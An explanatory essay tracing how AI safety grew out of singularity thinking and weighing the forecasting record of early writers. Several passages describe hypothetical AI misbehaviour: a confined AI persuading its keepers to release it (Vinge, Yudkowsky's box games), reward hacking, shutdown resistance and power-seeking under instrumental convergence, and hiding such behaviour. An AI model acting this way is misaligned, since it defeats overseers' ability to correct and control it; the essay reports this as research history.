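# How AI Safety Grew out of Singularity Thinking, and Whether Its Forecasting Record Should Affect Its Credibility

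## What is the technological singularity, and who first predicted it?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Mathematicians and computer scientists wrote about similar ideas from the 1950s onward, and novelists did so earlier. In the 2000s, a small group of people who took the prediction seriously began to ask how such an event could go well. Much of today's AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI, grew out of that group. The connection is strongest for the branch concerned with catastrophe from very capable systems.

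Several early writers predicted when superhuman machines would arrive, and some of those dates passed without the machines appearing. Critics of AI safety ask why anyone should trust warnings of human extinction from those writers' successors. Defenders answer that a wrong date does not affect the argument about what happens once the machines exist. Knowing what each early writer claimed helps in judging this dispute, because they disagreed with one another and some gave no dates.

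### Good's argument

The standard argument for a singularity comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits, and that such machines would design all the later ones.

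Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument for an intelligence explosion passes quickly over one step, since a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, fills this gap. If people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines people can design. Because it is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any they can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and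 so on.

Chalmers then broke the argument into three premises: there will be AI, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is roughly what most writers now call superintelligence. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, active prevention or a lack of interest in building such systems.

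Good's reasoning supports the last premise, but it depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought this was the most promising assumption for opponents to challenge. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains continue indefinitely but total only about 21%, so there is no intelligence explosion.

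A second loop, which concerns speed, often accompanies the first. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the speed would in theory be infinite. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985. Chalmers conceded that infinite speed is physically impossible, but he saw little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

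David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) attacked the growth assumption on the grounds that good ideas in most fields become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies used far more labour and capital. Thorstad also cited a 1960 model which implied that world population would become infinite by 2026 if the growth of the time continued.

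These figures are strong evidence that research usually gets harder. They apply less directly when the researchers are themselves what the research improves. Each advance then adds research effort but also uses up easy ideas, and the result depends on which effect is larger. The result may also differ between parts of the industry. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a modern version of Good's idea, distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Delays are longest in chip production because it requires new factories.

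Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people who quote him, including Chalmers, leave out this condition. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to restrain it. In the fuller passage, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good goes on to complain that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point.

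Good had already given a more detailed account in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed the date would be 1978. Good expected medicine to make giant strides every month, but also expected overpopulation and unemployment. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control because he feared that several would come into conflict.

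*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, traces the idea back further, to a 1959 lecture by Good. He wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

### Turing, von Neumann and Wiener

Turing had raised the prospect eight years before that lecture. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He had in mind Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*. In another warning from the same year, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting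 the power at strategic moments, the species should "feel greatly humbled". *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his view that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress speeding up, and Ulam does not mention superhuman machines.

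In the same obituary, Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity extremely likely, but none came. Ulam suspected that his friend took too exclusively rational a view of history, perhaps under the influence of game theory. This is one friend's recollection and proves little, but it is an early case of a forecaster with a good record raising a false alarm.

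Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a different kind of warning. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described existing draughts-playing programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. The programmers no longer fully controlled how the programs played.

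Wiener saw two dangers in this. People may be able to understand a machine in principle but not soon enough to step in, and the machine may pursue a purpose they don't really want. He compared such machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally, and to the broom that the sorcerer's apprentice sets to carrying water and cannot stop. He warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learns from war games might choose a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation, if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants. Where people cannot interrupt a machine in time, Wiener wrote, they must make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

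Researchers now call this the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Wiener's version doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time, but argued that machines could still be dangerous if they acted faster than people could follow. He reported that friends of his thought a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but declined to make any such prediction himself. A poor record of predicting when machines will reach a given ability therefore does little to discredit his warning, which people can test by building machines and observing what they do with the goals they are given.

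### Vinge's essay and the hopeful versions

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, first used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in a 1983 magazine piece. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* spread the term ten years later. In it, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

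Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Single computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", links between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He compared what would follow to the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. Vinge thought Good had foreseen this runaway growth in intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences".

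Most of the essay is about whether anyone could prevent or contain the singularity, and Vinge doubted both. He argued that each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning it only ensures someone else gets there first. He thought confinement would fail because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would set it free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour unrestricted machines. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer path, but by the end of the essay he was sure only that it deserved consideration.

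Vinge described several possible outcomes without choosing between them. One was physical extinction, which he thought might not be the most frightening possibility. Another was a golden age in which people became their own successors and could live as long as the universe allowed. He also described, as few such forecasters do, what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and machines would become very powerful but never become conscious.

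Other writers saw the same trends as mostly good news. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and looked forward to their inheriting the future. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a far larger public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he expected people to merge with their technology and overcome most disease and ageing. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers doubted forecasts that extrapolate from hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right software.

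### Three claims that share a name

By the mid-2000s, the word "singularity" covered several ideas. In a 2007 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing up three of them. The first is accelerating change, the view he associated with Kurzweil that technology speeds up its own development, so the future will bring more change than the past did. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to date particular inventions in advance. The second is the event horizon, Vinge's idea that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compared its strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

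The strong versions of these ideas contradict one another, though the modest versions support one another. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such descriptions, and the intelligence explosion, which would break the trend.

This affects what we can conclude from a missed date. Vinge is best known for his thesis about the limit to prediction, but he based his dates on a hardware curve, which is accelerating-change reasoning. If his window closes with no superhuman intelligence in sight, that would mostly count against extrapolating from the curve. It would be little evidence against Good's self-improvement loop, which could still start later. For the same reason, no date alone can confirm or refute Good's idea.

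### What makes a forecast gradable

Grading a forecast requires a clear event, a date and a probability, and few of the early statements supply all three. Good gave no probability for his guess of 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which means a probability above 50%. Turing's millennium does not end until the 2950s. Vinge gave unusually precise dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The dates are clear, but "surprised" does not specify a probability.

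With numbers and enough cases, graders can check a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For example:

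A forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of two events, and only the first happens. The forecaster's Brier score is [(0.7 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)²] ÷ 2 = (0.09 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.29.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and the forecaster did slightly worse than that on these two events. Two events are far too few to judge anyone by. Assessing calibration in particular takes dozens of forecasts, and most of the early writers left one or two.

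These tools suit timeline forecasts, which predict when an AI capability will arrive. Such forecasts come due one after another, so a record builds up. A risk forecast, which estimates the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, is hard to score. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If 2100 arrives safely, they score 0.01 and 0.0001. The second score is better, but both people thought a safe century was likely, so the outcome does little to show whose estimate was sounder. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Claims about how AI systems will behave, such as Wiener's about machines that take instructions literally, often come with no date or probability, but experimenters can test them on existing systems.

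## How did AI safety grow out of singularity thinking?

Much of AI safety began among people who wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible. Around 2000, one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started to doubt that a superintelligence would be good by default. He had just helped found an organisation to build one, and over the next several years it changed its purpose to preventing a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to a similar worry at Oxford through transhumanism, the movement to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. From about 2014, computer scientists with no attachment to the singularity took up parts of the problem and changed how people worked on it.

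### From a mailing list to an institute

In the 1990s the discussion took place largely on the mailing list of the Extropians, an online transhumanist community. Their name plays on "entropy", the tendency towards decay, which they thought living things should be able to defy. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler among the members, along with people who later helped start cryptocurrencies.

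Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post to the list, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library, reading a sentence about human history reaching a singularity, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, he published an essay, "Staring Into The Singularity". He announced the essay to the Extropians at seventeen in a 1996 message, *Sites*, and gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

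*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to pursue the singularity, along with an open-source AI industry. In February 2000, another mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), started for discussion of superintelligent AI and existential risk. That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms listed its main purpose until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

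The word "Friendly" was new, but Yudkowsky's plans changed little at first. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of several 2008 essays about his early mistakes, he said that from 1996 to 2000 he had planned to get "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", preferably by trying every approach at once. He had assumed that all progress towards superintelligence was good and carried no danger. When he began work on Friendly AI, he treated it as a contingency plan and still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

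### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

The young Yudkowsky believed that enough intelligence would bring morality with it. In 1997 he tried to prove that building a superintelligence was right whether or not this was so. His argument, as he reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, starts from uncertainty about whether life has any meaning. If it has none, every outcome has the same value, zero, and no choice is better than another. With p as the probability that life has meaning, the calculation comes to:

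Expected gain from building = p × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

If life has no meaning, no choice matters, so only the case where it has one affects the decision. People have failed for millennia to work out what that meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to find it. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the machine might kill everybody had to mean either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, in which case the objection had no force.

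Yudkowsky later found several faults in this reasoning. The worst was an assumption he had not noticed making, that if some chain of logic could compel every possible mind to act, that logic must be what people mean by "right". He had also used the possible meaninglessness of life as an excuse not to define "intelligence" or "meaning" carefully.

Yudkowsky's first doubt, in 2000, was about the zero in the second term. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalled wondering whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Presumably one of them was Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky saw this as a small problem to fix, and began working out how programmers might give a machine a fallback morality. That made him think for the first time about what they would have to write into the machine.

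The larger change came when he stopped thinking of intelligence as something like a human mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he traced this to a science fiction story he was writing, about a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to happen without any thought or desire. He already knew of two processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. The effect in his story was a third, and he generalised from the three to an "optimization process", which steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process needs a model linking actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. The model doesn't determine the ranking, so an equally capable system could steer towards any outcome. He concluded that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs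 to run.

In a comment on the essay, a reader named Roko objected that many minds, including his own, do not maximise a fixed function, and that committing to build a superintelligence that did seemed dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think humans maximise a fixed function either. The objection weakens any prediction that treats every advanced AI as a single-minded maximiser. It does not undermine the argument about morality, which requires only that a very capable mind can have bad aims.

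These essays are Yudkowsky's own memories, written six to twelve years after the events. He admitted that he was unsure of the order and even the years, and another commenter placed most of the change about a year earlier than he did. Documents from the time still support the outline of his account. The 1996 message shows where he started, and by 2001 he was publishing at length on how an AI could go wrong.

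In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), as quoted by readers, Yudkowsky wrote that he finally decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." In the comments, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed with this strategy. Legg thought anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful system, so the careful group would finish second and have no effect. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added later, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". Legg's first point has held up well, in that safety research grew quickly once there were capable systems to study.

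### Friendly AI and extrapolated volition

The institute's first long technical work was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as systems producing actions that benefit people and do not harm them, once those systems are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Because such systems might improve far past the human level, he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also thought designers should assume they could not restrain the AI by force.

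He therefore wanted the AI to share its makers' purpose. It would treat its current idea of friendliness as an approximation and correct it as it learned, so that it would act well even if the programmers had made a mistake. He held that much of the fear of AI came from imagining machines with human instincts. Selfishness, for example, evolved, and a designed mind would not have it automatically. In 2001 he was still not very worried about machines that grant wishes too literally, and said such scenarios came mostly from projecting human traits onto machines.

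Between 2002 and 2005 Yudkowsky used role-playing games to test the idea of confining an AI, which Vinge had also doubted. He played the confined AI and talked by text with a volunteer who could let it out. The institute's timeline lists three games from those years, and the volunteer released the AI in each. Three games with volunteers from his own circle are weak evidence about real systems, but they showed that a person who expects to keep an AI confined may still release it.

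By 2004 Yudkowsky had become much more worried about AIs that carry out wishes literally. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an AI whose makers press a reward button when it pleases them, and which then covers the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. Another AI, trained to make humans smile, fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky divided the problem into keeping a goal stable while a system rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and finding a kind of goal that would not lead an AI to wipe out humanity by accident, which he thought was the hardest part.

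Yudkowsky's proposal dealt with what goal to give a superintelligence. He used "volition" to mean what a person would choose if they knew the facts. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is for A and his volition is for B. A superintelligence should work out humanity's volition, or what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people we wish we were. It should act only where those wishes agree. The weight of a wish would depend on its strength and clarity as well as on how many people held it, so a firm preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. If the wishes were too chaotic to work out, the young AI would stop and call a programmer.

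*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) treats this as a design philosophy more than a workable plan, and points out that it leaves open how much agreement is enough. In 2004, Yudkowsky's plan for the institute was still to raise money, solve the technical problems and start a superintelligence before anyone else could start a worse one.

That ambition faded gradually. The institute's statement of purpose on its tax forms changed in 2007. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, whoever might set it off. Burden et al. could not find an exact date for the shift, and there may not have been one. The institute had gone from wanting any superintelligence, to wanting to build a friendly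 one first, to wanting to make the development of superintelligence less dangerous.

### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom approached the subject through academic philosophy. He had also studied physics, logic and computational neuroscience, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks. As Ough tells it, he worried that nanotechnology or machine intelligence might prevent humanity from reaching a transhuman future. The stakes therefore included what humanity might become as well as the lives of people now alive, and the definition of existential risk still covers both.

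In 2003 Bostrom published the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, in which an AI asked to improve a paperclip factory turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip manufacturing. Capping the order at a million paperclips does not obviously help, because the AI can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to keep turning matter into equipment for checking it.

In 2005 James Martin, an entrepreneur and writer on the future of computing, gave Oxford University more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history. A small part of it founded the Future of Humanity Institute, with enough to pay a few people for three years. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) calls superintelligence the institute's flagship topic. That was true by 2015, but Bostrom's first researchers worked mainly on the ethics of human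 enhancement and on what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had corresponded since their Extropian days. In 2008 Yudkowsky contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom co-edited, and the two later drafted a chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), for a Cambridge handbook. These works brought the ideas of a self-taught writer on mailing lists into academia.

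When machine learning began to advance quickly in the early 2010s, the Oxford institute ended most of its enhancement work. Bostrom was writing a book on catastrophic risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. He published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Burden et al. condense the argument he and others had made by then into a few steps. AI progress will jump suddenly to a general, goal-directed superintelligence that can dominate the world. Almost any goal it might have would lead it to cause a catastrophe. So building one will end in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

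The middle step rests on two ideas. The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion through his science fiction story. The second is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom developed from a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It is the idea that very different goals give a system reasons to do the same few things. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, gains resources and keeps that goal unchanged.

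Nate Soares and colleagues showed, in work that Burden et al. describe, that an off switch does not easily solve this. Suppose a system expects 10 points from finishing its task. If its makers assign 2 points to being switched off, it has a reason to resist, and if they assign 20, it has a reason to misbehave until someone presses the button. The system can still gain by gambling if they assign exactly 10, which seems to remove both incentives. It might take a risk with an even chance of 15 points or nothing, and force a shutdown whenever the gamble fails. On average it then gets (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points, more than the 10 it expects from doing the task properly.

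### Summits, blogs and effective altruism

These ideas first reached a wider public at the Singularity Summits, which the Singularity Institute ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel helped to start them. The institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and Thiel had backed a drive that matched donations up to $100,000. The Summits brought together AI researchers, donors and enthusiasts, and the speakers included both people who expected the singularity to go wonderfully and people who feared it would kill everyone. In 2012 the institute sold the event to Singularity University, a separate organization co-founded by Kurzweil, and soon afterwards the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

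Blogs reached a different audience. The economist Robin Hanson, who held a research post at Bostrom's institute, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there about reasoning, evidence and AI. Yudkowsky's posts became the first material for LessWrong, a community site. Readers often came for the essays on clear thinking and then became interested in the argument about AI. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about how sudden an intelligence explosion would be, and Yudkowsky's institute later published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

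Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good per pound or dollar, began in the same circles. Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early recruits, had read Peter Singer's argument that saving a distant child matters as much as saving one drowning nearby. In 2009 he met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, who helped him found Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ord first looked at neglected diseases in poor countries. To people who compared causes this way, slightly reducing the chance of human extinction could look like an even better use of money.

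Some readers saw the weakness in that reasoning from the start. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, Phil Goetz compared it to Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny probability decisive. Carl Shulman replied that people could compare AI with other extinction risks, such as asteroids, where money clearly buys safety. He said it would be right to neglect AI in favour of those risks if the probability of an AI disaster were low enough. His reply makes the case for AI safety depend on that probability, and therefore on forecasts.

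Effective altruists did not automatically accept the institute's claims. The charity evaluator GiveWell published a critical assessment of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). By 2016, however, Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, had made AI safety one of its main funding areas and given the renamed institute $500,000.

### The turn to machine learning

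Until 2014, few established AI researchers had publicly supported this group's concerns. In April of that year, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, co-wrote an article on superintelligence with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that dismissing superintelligence as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever".

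In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded the previous year, published an open letter signed by many AI experts. It called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which researchers could support without believing in an intelligence explosion. An accompanying document on research priorities discussed the chance of building systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. It said that estimates varied widely, but few researchers would say with great confidence that the probability was negligible. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and he was also among the backers of OpenAI, which started the same year.

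Pueyo repeated the suspicion that Musk had made the donation to head off public hostility to AI. He wrote that if this was true, the donation would be another technocratic move in a field that tended to exclude the public.

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which recast AI safety as a problem of accidents in machine-learning systems. Their main example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket to find out what happens. It might behave badly in an office after training in a factory, or need more supervision than its owners have time to give. "Concrete Problems" said that people could usefully discuss such accidents without discussing superintelligence.

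The robot that hides the mess has the same fault as Yudkowsky's AI with the reward button, because both raise their score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. But a graduate student could reproduce the robot's version in a small simulation, try a fix and publish the result. By 2016 a researcher could work on AI safety without having heard of the Extropians. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field as closely tied to transhumanism from 2000 to 2012 and as separating from it over the following decade.

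### What the field kept and what it dropped

The argument for AI safety no longer depends on an intelligence explosion, though that remains one possible route to disaster. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", pointed out that inventors usually build slightly worse versions of a technology before the one that transforms the world, especially when many people are working on it. He then described how gradual progress could also end badly. In his scenario, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable substitutes, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of the real aims, such as less crime. The measurements improve while people lose the ability to correct the systems.

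The idea of instrumental goals also survived, though it drew heavier criticism. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher in the field, offered an analogy with aeroplanes. Only one of the possible combinations of open and closed windows has every window closed, yet aeroplanes fly that way because designers choose it. Similarly, we can infer little about the AI systems engineers will select from the fact that most possible systems would seek power. Burden et al. accept the point but doubt that it removes the danger, because a system might learn to hide power-seeking behaviour before anyone had selected against it. Whether selection would prevent such behaviour is therefore a question for experiments on real systems.

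AI safety kept the existential stakes of singularity thinking almost unchanged, along with the assumption that the first superintelligence will be either friendly or hostile, depending on how well its makers specify its goals. Pueyo traced this assumption to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* and objected that it makes a political problem look like a technical one. In his thought experiment, AI systems serve competing firms perfectly well, yet most people might gain nothing from the economic growth, or even fail to survive it, because wages fall to the bare minimum or below while food and other essentials become more expensive. AI governance researchers have since taken up such questions, but much technical work still starts from Yudkowsky's division between friendly and hostile AI.

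Researchers dropped or weakened other parts of singularity thinking. The institute stopped trying to be the first to build superintelligence, and Bostrom's group largely set aside human enhancement. Researchers also relaxed the assumption that the danger must come from a single agent maximising one fixed function. Drexler, for instance, proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services. Few people now try to write out a complete goal system by hand, because modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data.

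### The other ancestors

Norbert Wiener stated the central problem in 1960, forty years before the Singularity Institute was founded, but his influence on its founders is hard to find. In his essays about changing his mind, Yudkowsky credits an unfinished story of his own and his thinking about evolution. A later writer, Jonah Sinick, pointed out the similarity between Wiener's and Yudkowsky's arguments in 2013. Russell, however, openly built on Wiener. In 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had put the problem clearly and that "we still have not solved it". The legal scholar Richard Posner also discussed the danger at some length in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The worry is less likely to be a quirk of one subculture if several people reached it independently.

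Long before AI safety was a field, engineers who built aircraft and medical devices had methods for finding how a system can fail and checking that it meets its specification. The 2015 research priorities drew on those methods in dividing technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Machine-learning researchers had their own reasons to study robustness, since a model that works on its training data but fails on new data is a bad product. Statisticians were writing about that problem by 2000, and in 2013 researchers found that changes to an image too small for people to see could make a neural network misidentify it.

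Any estimate of how much of the field came from each source has to be rough, and neither Burden et al. nor the timeline of the field gives a figure. In the branch concerned with catastrophe, singularity thinkers supplied the main arguments, much of the vocabulary, the first organisations and several of the early donors. Most of the methods that researchers now use came from machine learning. Work on robustness would probably exist in much the same form even if nobody had written about a singularity.

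Some of the most widely used results came from both machine learning and concern about superintelligence. Christiano and Jan Leike, who both worried about superintelligence, spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute and then helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this machine learning technique, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. According to Ough, every major language model now relies on it. A model trained this way may find ways to win approval without deserving it, which is a fault that Yudkowsky described in 2004.

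## How accurate were the early predictions of human-level machines?

The famous forecasts that put human-level AI before 2012 were all too early. Two of the best-known later dates, Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and the end of Vernor Vinge's window in 2030, have not yet passed, and they look much more plausible in late 2026 than they did in 2012. Studies of the wider record show that forecasters disagreed by decades and often chose a date about twenty years away. People who have graded the predictions still disagree about how much skill went into them, partly because they chose different samples and counted different things as correct.

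### The dated predictions

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | An ultraintelligent machine (a guess) | 1978 | Failed |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
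| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Failed |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed, but he disputed the quotation |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer fast enough for humanlike ability | 2010 | The speed arrived, the ability did not |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
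| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, also predicted that, by the same ten-year deadline, computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. None of this had happened by 1968. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. Norbert Wiener's friends were more accurate about master-level chess, which a program reached in 1983, two years before their wide range of dates ended.

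A 1970 article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach quotes Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, and the quotation fits poorly with his 1967 prediction, which allowed a whole generation. The 1967 prediction also failed, so it counts against his record even if the disputed quotation is excluded.

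I. J. Good's 1965 forecast is harder to assess. Someone who gives an event a 55% chance should expect it not to happen nearly half the time, so one miss is weak evidence about the forecaster's judgement.

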